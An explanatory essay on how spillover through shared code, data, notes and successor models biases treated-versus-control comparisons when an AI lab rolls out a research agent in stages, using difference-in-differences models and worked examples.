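# Spillover between treated and control teams when one AI lab rolls out AI tools in stages

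## What a staggered rollout inside one lab is meant to measure

Suppose an AI lab has twenty research teams and a new agent, an AI system that can write code, run experiments and work on a task for hours by itself. In a staggered rollout, the lab gives the agent to ten teams in March and to the other ten in July. Between March and July, it can compare the output of the teams that have the agent (the treated teams) with that of the teams still waiting for it (the control teams).

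AI developers have adopted safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger precautions once their models reach certain capabilities. In several of these frameworks, the ability to automate AI research is one of those capabilities, as Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). A developer with such a commitment needs to know how much AI already speeds up its own research, and the gap between the treated and control teams seems to measure this.

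Asking staff is not a very good way to measure a new agent's effect on their work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes staff surveys among its fourteen proposed metrics, along with randomized trials on set research tasks. But in May 2026 the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from the developer Anthropic that relied partly on such a survey, and concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk. This was partly because of the sample and the framing of the questions, and partly because METR had earlier found that people are poorly calibrated when they answer questions of this kind. With a staggered rollout, nobody has to guess how work would go without the new agent, because ten teams are working without it.

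### The output nobody sees

Over the spring, team $i$ would produce some amount of research with the agent, written $Y_i(1)$, and some amount without it, written $Y_i(0)$. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923, according to Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The effect of the agent on the team is the difference, $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$.

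The trouble is that a team either has the agent that spring or does not. With output counted in finished experiments per week (a crude measure, but it will do for an example), the lab's records for two of its teams might look like this:

| Team | Has the agent? | Output with it | Output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 14 | ? |
| B | no | ? | 11 |

The lab can use other teams' output in place of the question marks, which even careful record-keeping can't fill in. If it drew lots in March to decide who went first, the treated and control teams should be alike on average, so the control teams' average output can fill in for the missing numbers in the last column. The measured gap is the treated teams' average output minus the control teams' average output at the same time.

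### The no-interference assumption

The notation $Y_i(0)$, with a single number in the brackets, assumes that what team B produces without the agent is the same whichever other teams have it. The statistician David Cox set out this condition in his 1958 book *Planning of Experiments*. Donald Rubin later made it part of what he named the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. In a 1986 statement quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020), Rubin required a unit's outcome to be the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive".

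To state the assumption exactly, one has to start from the notation that does without it. Let $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_{20})$ list every team's access, with a 1 for each team that has the agent and a 0 for each that does not. In general a team's output may depend on the whole list, so it is $Y_i(\mathbf{x})$. The no-interference assumption says that

$$Y_i(\mathbf{x}) = Y_i(\mathbf{x}') \quad \text{whenever } x_i = x_i'.$$

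The assumption is that team $i$ produces the same amount under any two rollout schedules that treat it the same way. Only if this holds can we replace the long list of every team's treatment status with a single 0 or 1 for team $i$'s own status.

Athey and Imbens (2016) point out in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that, without the assumption that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, each of $N$ units has $2^N$ potential outcomes. In a lab of twenty teams, each team would then have 1,048,576 possible outputs instead of two, and the lab would still observe only one of them.

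In many experiments it is harmless to assume that treating one unit does not affect another. The assumption usually fails for vaccines, because one person's vaccination changes the chance that a neighbour catches the disease, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* treats this failure as the source of the effects that vaccine researchers want to measure. A research lab is more like the vaccine case than like a field trial with separate plots. If a treated team uses the agent to speed up the lab's shared training code, a control team that runs its experiments on that code the next morning will produce more, even though its own access to the agent has not changed.

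The second half of SUTVA, which Ding calls consistency, requires that the treatment not come in several versions. This assumption is also doubtful. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed sixteen researchers with experience running trials of AI's effect on human performance, and some described models that changed mid-study without notice. If the lab updates the agent in May for all treated teams at once, the comparison with control teams is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing tool over one particular spring. If only some treated teams get the update, the treatment is no longer the same for all of them.

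### Own effect, spillover and total effect

Once a team's output can depend on other teams' access to the agent, "the effect of the agent" could mean several quantities. Infectious disease researchers worked out how to distinguish them. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out definitions by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, which account for both whether a person was vaccinated and what proportion of the group was. In a lab, the counterpart of that proportion is the treated share, the fraction of teams that have the agent.

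Here are some invented figures for the average team, again in experiments per week.

| Other teams that have the agent | A team without it | A team with it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 13 |
| half | 11 | 14 |
| all | 12 | 16 |

The own effect is the change in a team's output when that team gains access and every other team's access stays the same. It is the difference across a row, which is $14 - 11 = 3$ when half of the other teams are treated.

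Spillover is any effect of one team's access on another team's output, and it appears as a change down a column. If a control team goes from 10 to 11 experiments a week when half the lab gets the agent, it has gained one experiment a week from other teams' access. Spillover could just as easily reduce output, for instance if the treated teams filled the queue for the lab's computers.

The total effect is average output if every team had the agent minus average output if no team had it. In the table, this is the difference between two opposite corners, $16 - 10 = 6$.

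Write $m_1(s)$ and $m_0(s)$ for the average output of a team with and without the agent when a share $s$ of the other teams has it. Then

$$\underbrace{m_1(1) - m_0(0)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{m_1(1) - m_0(1)}_{\text{own effect, all others treated}} + \underbrace{m_0(1) - m_0(0)}_{\text{spillover on a team without the agent}}$$

which in the example is $6 = 4 + 2$. One can also take the other route through the table, giving a single team the agent first and then everyone else, and get $6 = 3 + 3$. Either way the total effect includes the spillovers. If there were none, every row of the table would be the same, and the own effect and the total effect would be the same number. The whole case for reading a lab-wide speed-up off a comparison of teams depends on that equality.

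(Vaccine researchers say "direct effect" for the own effect and "indirect effect" for spillover. Their "total effect" can compare any two levels of coverage, and the one defined here is the case that runs from nobody to everybody.)

A safety threshold concerns the total effect, because risk depends on how fast the whole lab improves its models when everyone has the agent, with the effects of shared code and borrowed ideas included. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. That question is about the whole company, although METR did not test the model against any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A comparison of teams in June covers only the middle row of the table. It is meant to estimate the own effect, which is 3, so it would understate the total effect of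 6. With other kinds of spillover, it could overstate the total effect.

Researchers can also estimate the lab-wide figure directly by comparing a lab with its own past. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the factor of two ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and METR called the 80% tentative. METR could not observe how Anthropic would have done without AI over the same period, so the attribution has to rest on judgement. This is a large part of the appeal of a control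 group inside the lab, even one that answers a narrower question. The measurement also matters now, because METR's review of the company's August 2026 risk report found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### Staged access and difference-in-differences

Labs have reasons besides measurement to stage access. An agent that can run code on internal systems may misbehave in ways that testing did not reveal, and it is safer to discover this with ten teams than with twenty. A new model may also be expensive to run, and the lab may at first lack the computing capacity to serve everyone. The teams still waiting for access can then serve as a control group with little extra effort. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased rollouts an underused opportunity because "you can't give [the new technology]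 to everybody all at once anyways".

The quality of the control group depends on why some teams got the agent first. Paskov and colleagues are hopeful about cases where operational limits, such as infrastructure, determine the order. A lab left to itself will often start instead with the teams that are keenest or whose work best suits the agent. Those teams may well have been more productive already, in which case the measured gap combines the agent's effect with that earlier difference.

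The early teams in the example may have been a little stronger from the start. The standard way to correct for this is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control teams from the change in the treated teams over the same period.

| | February | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated from March | 11 | 15 | +4 |
| Waiting until July | 9 | 10 | +1 |

In June, the treated teams run 5 more experiments a week than the control teams, but a gap of 2 already existed in February. Difference-in-differences removes that earlier gap by subtracting the control teams' change from the treated teams' change. This gives $4 - 1 = 3$, the own effect in the middle row of the earlier table. The method also removes anything that raises all teams' output equally. If the lab had opened a new data center in April that let every team run two more experiments a week, the changes would have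 been +6 and +3, and the answer would still be 3.

This comparison works only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The lab can check whether the groups' output moved together in the months before March, but even if it did, the trends could have diverged afterward without the agent. For example, some teams may be keen to adopt the agent because their projects are about to speed up.

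The method needs the no-interference assumption as well as parallel trends. In this example there was no data center, and the waiting teams' gain of 1 is spillover from the agent. The calculation subtracts that gain just as it would subtract the effect of new hardware, and the four averages give no way to tell the two cases apart.

The comparison also lasts only four months. In July the waiting teams get the agent and the lab has no control group left, so the rollout can't cleanly measure effects that take longer to appear.

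### What the control teams work with

In 2026, teams "without the agent" are almost always still working with AI. While they wait, they keep whatever model they had in February, which was probably the lab's best model a few months earlier.

A lab could take AI away from some teams to get a cleaner control group, but METR's experience with open-source programmers suggests this would work poorly. In a study that began in August 2025, METR had 57 developers submit tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done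 without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. These developers were paid by the hour to follow the protocol, and researchers at a frontier lab, who have deadlines and easy access to the model, would be unlikely to comply better.

METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dropped the AI-free control group. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure how much faster either group worked than people with no AI.

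A staggered rollout has the same limitation. $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome when a team has the old model, so the own effect and the total effect are both effects of replacing one generation of model with the next. Paskov and colleagues point out more generally that a control condition is always relative to the tools people already have; one of their interviewees noted that even the first coding assistants replaced autocomplete. The measured gap can therefore shrink without the new agent getting any worse, for example if the lab improves the old model in May.

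This matters most when a threshold refers to a fixed starting point, such as the pace of research before AI assistance. Three rollouts in a row might each correctly show that the new model makes teams 1.2 times as fast as the last one did. Each gain looks modest, but if the gains multiply, the teams are now working 1.73 times as fast as before the first rollout, and no single comparison measured the total gain. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this sort of thing a "boiling frog" problem. Multiplying the three results gives only a rough estimate, because the teams will be doing different work by the third rollout, and nobody will have measured how much the first model would have sped up that work.

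## How spillover distorts the gap between treated and control teams

Even for a single upgrade from one AI model to the next, the measured gap between treated and control teams can be far from the total effect. A simple mathematical model shows how far off the gap is and whether it is too large or too small.

Let $m$ be a team's output when no team in the lab has the new agent. If only one team gets the agent, its output rises by $t$. When a share $s$ of teams has the agent, spillover changes each treated team's output by $as$ and each control team's output by $bs$. So a treated team produces $m + t + as$ and a control team produces $m + bs$. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are positive if other teams' access helps and negative if it hurts. They can differ, for instance if a team needs its own access to the agent to make full use of what other teams build with it.

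The measured gap is

$$(m + t + as) - (m + bs) = t + (a - b)s.$$

The total effect, which runs from no team having the agent to every team having it ($s = 1$), is

$$(m + t + a) - m = t + a.$$

Subtracting the gap from the total effect leaves

$$(1 - s)a + sb.$$

The $sb$ part is what the control teams have already gained from other teams' access. Although the agent caused that gain, it shrinks the gap by raising the control teams' output. The $(1 - s)a$ part is what the treated teams would still gain if the rest of the lab got the agent too. If a lab treats only a few teams, little spillover reaches the control group, but the gap leaves out almost all of $a$. If it treats nearly every team, the few remaining control teams have already gained almost all of $b$. When $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, no treated share eliminates the error.

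(Real spillover need not grow in a straight line. It might stay small until most of the lab has the agent and then jump. That would change the sizes below, but the problem would be the same.)

### Three labs with the same gap

In three hypothetical labs, $m = 100$ experiments a month, $t = 20$, and half the teams have the agent. The labs differ only in their spillover, which for simplicity is equally strong for treated and control teams.

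| Spillover | $a$ and $b$ | Treated teams | Control teams | Measured gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Helpful | 30 | 135 | 115 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful | −16 | 112 | 92 | 20 | 4 |

All three labs would report that the agent adds 20 experiments a month. Giving every team the agent would raise output by half where spillover is helpful, but by 4% where it is harmful, because there each team would lose most of its own gain once the others had the agent too.

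Choosing the treated teams at random or adding more teams would not help, since a bigger experiment would only estimate the 20 more precisely. In all three labs, 20 is the correct own effect but not the total effect.

Expressing the gap as a percentage distorts it slightly more. Treated teams are 20% ahead of control teams with no spillover, 17% ahead with helpful spillover and 22% ahead with harmful spillover, so the lab that gains most from the agent reports the smallest percentage.

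A control-team average of 115 or 92 doesn't show whether spillover helped or hurt, because new hardware or a deadline could also have moved it from 100. A lab can still estimate a range for the agent's effect if it assumes a limit on such other changes, as Mealli and Viviens (2025) show in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*. Suppose that without the agent, average output would have moved by at most 5 in either direction since February. In the lab with helpful spillover, the control teams rose from 100 to 115, so the agent raised their output by between 10 and 20. The treated teams rose from 100 to 135, so they gained between 30 and 40. This calculation doesn't use the gap between the two groups, but it depends on the limit of 5. At a company that adds staff and computers every quarter, a limit that small would be hard to defend.

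### When the gap is a bound

A lab may know the direction of spillover without knowing its size. If it is confident that spillover helps both treated and control teams, then $(1 - s)a + sb$ is positive and the gap is a lower bound on the total effect. If spillover hurts both groups, the gap is an upper bound.

When spillovers onto treated and control teams have opposite signs, the gap between the teams can overstate the total effect at one stage of the rollout and understate it at another. For example, treated teams might get in one another's way ($a = -10$) while control teams benefit from what the treated teams build ($b = 30$). If the direct effect is $t = 20$, the total effect is $20 - 10 = 10$.

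| Treated share | Treated teams | Control teams | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 119 | 103 | 16 |
| 25% | 117.5 | 107.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| 80% | 112 | 124 | −12 |

At 10% the gap is too large, and at 25% it happens to be right. At 80% the lab would conclude that the agent slows teams down, although every team produces more than it would have if nobody had the agent.

Mealli and Viviens prove a bound that needs only the sign of the spillover on the control group. If that spillover is helpful, the difference-in-differences estimate is a lower bound on how much the treated units have gained from the rollout so far, which is $t + as$ in the model. To extend the bound to $t + a$, their gain once every team has the tools, a lab also has to know whether its treated teams would gain or lose when the remaining teams join.

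The gap can be positive even if the agent helped no one. With $a = b = -60$ and half the lab treated, treated teams produce 90 and control teams 70. The gap is still 20, but both groups are worse off than before. Mealli and Viviens rule this out by also assuming that the treatment affects the treated group at least as strongly as the control group, in whichever direction. The sign of the estimate then matches the sign of the effect on the treated group. The assumption seems reasonable for most tools, but a team that loses its computers to other teams' agents could easily lose more than those teams gain.

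Spillover may have inflated the estimate in a famous study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after. Average employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania, so the estimated effect was a gain of 2.75. Most of that figure comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvania workers crossed the border for better pay, the decline was partly spillover. If spillover caused the whole decline, and employment in both states would have stayed flat without the increase, the effect in New Jersey was 0.59.

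### Two places where spillover enters

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, splits the bias into two parts. The control group's change over time includes spillover, so it no longer shows what would have happened without the treatment. The treated group's change includes spillover too, because treated units affect each other. In the notation used here,

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{t}_{\text{effect of treatment alone}} + \underbrace{as}_{\text{spillover on treated teams}} - \underbrace{bs}_{\text{spillover on control teams}}.$$

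How much of this counts as bias depends on what the lab wants to know. In the lab with helpful spillover, where the gap is 20, there are three candidates:

| Effect of the agent on | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a team that has it alone | $t$ | 20 |
| the treated teams, from the rollout so far | $t + as$ | 35 |
| the whole lab, if every team had it | $t + a$ | 50 |

The gap matches the effect on a lone team only because the two spillovers, both 15, cancel out. Butts calls the figure of 35 the "total effect", since a government evaluating a regional program usually wants to know what the program did as carried out. A lab that plans to give everyone the agent needs the figure of 50 instead.

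Butts applies the method to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal program that built dams and supplied cheap electricity. An ordinary comparison of counties inside and outside the region suggests that between 1940 and 2000 the program cut agricultural employment by 5.1% per decade and raised manufacturing employment by 5.6% per decade. But counties up to 200 miles outside the region also lost agricultural jobs, apparently because workers left for factories in the valley, so the ordinary comparison understated the agricultural decline. Once Butts allows for spillover, the estimated decline grows to 7.4%. Nearby counties seem to have lost manufacturing jobs as well, though some of those estimates are imprecise. The ordinary comparison therefore overstated the manufacturing gain, which shrinks to 3.5% after the adjustment and is no longer statistically significant.

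The correction works because Butts can use counties more than 200 miles away as a clean control group, assuming that spillover does not reach that far. Teams in one lab share a codebase, a computing cluster and a lunchroom, so probably none of them is beyond the reach of spillover. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, show that when spillover reaches every unit, comparing units cannot recover the total effect without strong extra assumptions. They propose using each unit's past output to forecast what it would have produced without treatment. This requires no clean controls, but the forecast has to correctly predict how output would have grown anyway, which gets harder with every month.

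It can also be hard to find controls that are both similar to the treated group and free of spillover. Butts points to two studies of Empowerment Zones, poor neighbourhoods where the US government gave businesses tax incentives. One used neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone as controls and found no significant effect on poverty. The other used rejected applicant areas, most of them far away, and found large reductions. Helpful spillover across the zone boundary would explain the difference. In a lab, the best match for a treated team is probably one working on the same problem with the same code, and that team is also likely to receive the most spillover.

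### What changes when teams start in waves

So far the lab has had one treated group and one control group. With several waves, analysts usually fit a regression with a constant for each team, a constant for each month, and a coefficient for having the agent. Writing $q$ for the month and $D_{iq}$ for whether team $i$ has the agent in it, the regression is

$$Y_{iq} = \alpha_i + \lambda_q + \beta D_{iq} + \varepsilon_{iq}.$$

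Economists call this two-way fixed effects. The month constant $\lambda_q$ absorbs anything that affects the whole lab, including any spillover that reaches all teams equally. If the lab with helpful spillover gives the tools to a quarter of its teams at a time, spillover raises everyone's output by 7.5, then 15, then 22.5, then 30. The regression puts all of this into the month constants and gives $\beta = 20$, so the spillover looks like a lab-wide rise in output unrelated to the tools.

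The estimate also drifts when control teams gain more from spillover than treated teams do. Take $t = 20$, $a = 0$ and $b = 16$. The gap is 16 when a quarter of the lab has the agent, 12 at half and 8 at three quarters. The total effect is 20 throughout, and the gap shrinks only because the control teams receive more spillover with each wave, but the agent seems to be becoming less useful.

When waiting teams get the agent, analysts often measure their gain from the month just before, but earlier waves may already have affected them by then. Suppose the April teams share code with the March teams and rise from 100 in February to 110 in March, before they have the agent themselves. In April they get it and reach 120, while the teams still waiting, whose work is unrelated, stay at 100. The April teams gained 10 measured from March, but 20 measured from February, when nobody had the agent. *Identification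 and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) addresses this problem by using one baseline for every wave, from a time when no unit was treated or exposed. A lab with good records can do this easily, although an older baseline means that the groups' trends have to stay parallel for longer.

Teams that already have the agent can also end up in the control group. *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, an R package guide on CRAN, explains that the two-way regression uses units whose treatment status is not changing as controls for units whose status is. Comparing newly treated units with units that are still waiting is fine, but comparing them with units that started earlier distorts the estimate when effects build up over time.

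An example without spillover shows why. In it, the agent adds 10 to a team's output in its first quarter of use and 25 in its second, as people learn to work with it. Early teams start in spring and late teams in summer. Between those quarters, the late teams improve by 10 and the early teams by another 15, so using the early teams as controls gives an estimated effect of −5, even though the agent raised every team's output.

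*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) avoids such comparisons by estimating a separate effect for each wave in each period, using only units that are still untreated as controls. Analysts can then average these effects using weights they choose. If every unit eventually gets the treatment, the method cannot estimate effects for the last wave, or for any wave once the last one has started. It also assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own start date. A lab that uses this method relies entirely on waiting teams as controls, and spillover contaminates those teams more with each wave.

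Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers and compared the older two-way regression with two newer methods. The two estimates had opposite signs in 12% to 15% of comparisons, but they also differed significantly from each other in only 3% to 4%. Hull also notes that random start dates remove the risk of a sign reversal from this source, so a lab that draws lots for its waves probably faces little of this risk. But the regression and the newer methods all assume no interference, so agreement between them is not evidence that spillover is small.

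The older regression may give some comparisons negative weight. Butts points out that the direction of the bias then can't be inferred from the direction of spillover alone. A lab that wants to call its estimate a lower bound should compare each wave directly with teams still waiting for the tools.

### Deworming in Kenyan schools

*Worms*, a 2004 paper by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, describes a staggered rollout in western Kenya that ran into these problems. A charity provided deworming drugs at 75 primary schools in three groups of 25, which started in 1998, 1999 and 2001. It listed the schools alphabetically within each area and assigned every third school to the same group, which is close to random assignment. Intestinal worms spread through contaminated soil and water, so treating one child also protects others nearby.

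Earlier deworming trials had often randomized individual children. Miguel and Kremer argued that such trials underestimate the drugs' benefits in two ways. Untreated children get healthier too, which narrows the gap between the groups, and the trials don't count that improvement as a benefit.

The program gave the drugs to whole schools, which kept much of the spillover inside the treated group. Miguel and Kremer measured the spillover between schools by comparing schools that had the same number of pupils nearby but, by chance, different numbers of treated pupils. They reported that the program cut absenteeism in treated schools by about a quarter. They also reported that infections fell and attendance rose among untreated children, both in the treated schools and in neighbouring ones.

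In 2015 Alexander Aiken, Calum Davey and colleagues published two reanalyses. One found that the original code had counted only the twelve nearest schools when measuring nearby treatment, so it missed many schools between three and six kilometres away. After the correction, the gains inside treated schools remained, but there was little evidence that attendance had risen in neighbouring schools, and the combined effect on attendance was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The other analysed the data as a medical trial and found that the evidence on attendance was weaker when each year was taken separately.

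Miguel and Kremer, replying with Joan Hamory Hicks, accepted the coding error but not the conclusion. They argued that the corrected data still showed spillover within about three kilometres. Farther out, the estimates had become so imprecise that including them in the total mostly added noise. The disagreement about the total effect was largely about how far from a treated school to count spillover. They also objected that analyzing each year separately reduced statistical power, and that the medical-trial analysis ignored spillover onto the schools still waiting for the drugs, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

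## Shared code, AI-built infrastructure and shared models

Shared code is the most direct route for spillover between teams at an AI lab. Most teams build their training program from one that the lab keeps in a common repository, a store of code that every team can copy from and propose changes to.

### One change to the training code

Suppose a treated team asks its agent why its training runs are slow. The agent times each step and finds that the chips sit idle for a fifth of every run, waiting for the next batch of data. It rewrites the loading code so that the data is ready in time, which cuts a ten-hour run to eight hours. The new code passes the automatic tests, a colleague approves it, and the agent merges it into the common version. The next day, a control team starts an experiment from the common version, and its run also takes eight hours instead of ten. Nobody on the control team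 has used the new agent, and perhaps nobody there has noticed the change. But if running time limits how many experiments the team can do, it can now do a quarter more.

Economists would call the faster code a public good, because one team's use of it leaves no less for the others and the lab has no reason to keep any team from using it. The lab benefits when control teams use the code too, but their gains make a comparison with treated teams understate the effect of the AI tools.

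Suppose twenty teams each run 100 experiments a month when none of them has the agent. The agent lets a team run 10 more a month through work that stays inside the team, such as its own analysis scripts. Each treated team's agent also merges improvements that let every team in the lab, including its own, run 2 more experiments a month.

| Teams with the agent | A treated team | A control team | Measured gap |
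|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 102 | 10 |
| 10 | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| 19 | 148 | 138 | 10 |
| 20 | 150 | none left | none |

The total effect is 50 experiments. Shared improvements account for 40 of them, and none of those 40 appear in the gap between treated and control teams. The gap is slightly smaller than the own effect of 12, because control teams also gain the 2 experiments that a team gains from its own agent's merged code.

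In practice, the gap between treated and control teams would include a little of the benefit, because faster code is worth more to a team with more experiments to run, and because a treated team has an improvement to itself until it merges it. That head start hardly matters if merging takes a day, but if it takes a month, the gap will include some of the gain. So a lab that shares code promptly would report a smaller effect than a lab whose teams delay merging, even though the first lab gets more out of the agent.

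Sharing code also takes time. A treated team that spends two weeks making a private fix safe for everyone to use runs fewer experiments of its own in those weeks, which can push the gap between treated and control teams below zero. Infrastructure teams are the extreme case of sharing, since shared code is their whole job. If one of them gets the agent, every research team may speed up by the same amount, whether it is treated or control.

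Following the same people over time can instead overstate the effect of adopting AI tools. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Meanwhile, their colleagues' agents were presumably improving the code they worked with. Unless the analysis removes changes common to the whole company, a before-and-after comparison counts any resulting gains as effects of the employee's own adoption.

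### Data, evaluations and notes

Shared data creates spillover much as shared code does, but the benefit may be harder to count. If a treated team's agent removes duplicated pages from a shared collection of training text, control teams that use the new version will train better models. They will run no more experiments than before, so a lab that counts experiments would miss the gain in both groups. Teams also tend to stay on one version of a dataset to keep their results comparable from month to month. The spillover then occurs all at once when they switch versions, weeks after the improvement was made.

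Changes to evaluation tools, the programs that test how good a model is, can also distort the results, because the lab may use these tools to measure output. An agent that cuts a three-hour test to twenty minutes helps every team, as in the training example. But if the agent fixes a scoring bug that had marked some correct answers wrong, scores rise for every team that installs the fix, even though no model has improved. If the treated teams install it first, their higher scores look like an effect of the agent. The lab can avoid this by rescoring both groups' models with the same version of the tool.

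Notes written for agents can also cause spillover. A team may keep a file that explains how to launch a job, which settings crash it and which test failures are harmless, and its agents read the file at the start of each task. Once the new agent has worked out an awkward launch procedure and written it down, a control team's older agent can follow the instructions and stop failing at that step. The older model becomes more useful without retraining, even if nobody on the control team has read the notes.

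There is some evidence that agents do this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes over 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Any team that ran into those errors would have benefited, whether or not it had access to the model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, based on colleagues' accounts, that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Fewer people came to several support teams' help sessions in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and began improving other systems instead. In a staggered rollout, treated researchers would be the first to stop asking for help. Support staff could then spend the freed time on systems that control teams also use.

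### The next model

AI labs have a spillover channel that few other workplaces share, because treated teams help make the next version of the tool. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents already write most of the research code at frontier companies, generate and filter training data, and supply the scores that later stages of training use to reinforce good answers. The lab then gives the finished model to everybody, including the control teams.

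Some of this can reach control teams during the comparison. The lab might use data from the new agent to improve the older, cheaper model that control teams still use. The model keeps its name, so the control condition appears unchanged, but the control teams' output rises and the gap between treated and control teams shrinks.

More often, the successor will arrive after the comparison ends in July. The next rollout then compares the successor with the agent, but that comparison can't show that the successor came early. Suppose again that each model makes teams 1.2 times as fast as the previous one. If a new model arrives every six months, teams are 1.44 times as fast after a year. If AI help shortens the interval to four months, they are 1.73 times as fast, but the speedup measured in each rollout would still be 1.2.

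Comparing a lab with its own past does cover this channel, because a successor model that arrives early raises the pace at which models improve. METR assessed Anthropic this way, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

### When shared code does harm

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little context. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Anthropic does not say whether a person or an AI wrote the upgrade. Because the jobs ran on shared systems, a fix by one agent could restore them all, including those of any team that had no agent of its own.

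Breakages can also widen the gap between treated and control teams. Suppose a faulty change interrupts every team's work. Treated teams repair the damage with the new agent and lose one experiment each, while control teams take longer with the older model and lose four each. The gap grows by three experiments per team, and the lab would record this as a larger benefit from the agent, even though every team lost output.

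Defects that don't cause crashes may be worse. Data-loading code that silently skips a tenth of the data makes runs shorter and results less reliable, and a control team might build a month of experiments on it. Agents are also more dependable at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from figures OpenAI published in November, that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Somebody usually notices a failed task, so a high failure rate doesn't mean that a lot of bad code gets merged. The effect on control teams depends on how many failures pass the tests.

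Even code that works can be a burden if there is a lot of it and nobody nearby wrote it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic document warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Whoever modifies that code next then has a harder job, probably more so on a team with a weaker agent to explain it. Anthropic's staff do not all agree about the quality of Claude's code. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but the code Claude merged in 2025 may still be in use.

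People write bugs too, so the harm from an agent is only the damage beyond what human code would have done. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Chan and colleagues considered it unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They propose that companies tag AI-generated work when it is made and track what fraction later proves defective, at each level of human oversight. For a rollout, the lab could also log who repairs each defect. The hours that control teams spend repairing treated teams' changes would be a fairly direct measure of one part of the harm. (Extra code also adds to reviewers' workload and to the queue for computers, which are separate channels.)

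### How much AI-written code there is

Labs have published several figures on the amount of AI work inside them. These figures suggest that control teams are heavily exposed, although no lab designed them to measure exposure.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | over 90% (November 2026) | over 80% (May 2026) | Pistillo and colleagues; Anthropic |
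| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | flat from 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of a small training program in Anthropic's test | about 52 times (April 2026) | about 3 times (May 2025) | Anthropic |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | about 30,000 (August 2026) | none published | Pistillo and colleagues |
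| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organization | 5.7 (November 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | Pistillo and colleagues; OpenAI |

Claude writes over 90% of merged code at Anthropic, so a control team there could hardly avoid running AI-written code. But only the new agent's code counts as spillover, and the 90% covers every version of Claude and every team. In a rollout, the control teams' older model would write a large part of it. The figure is also a share of merged code, not of all the code in use, some of which people wrote years ago.

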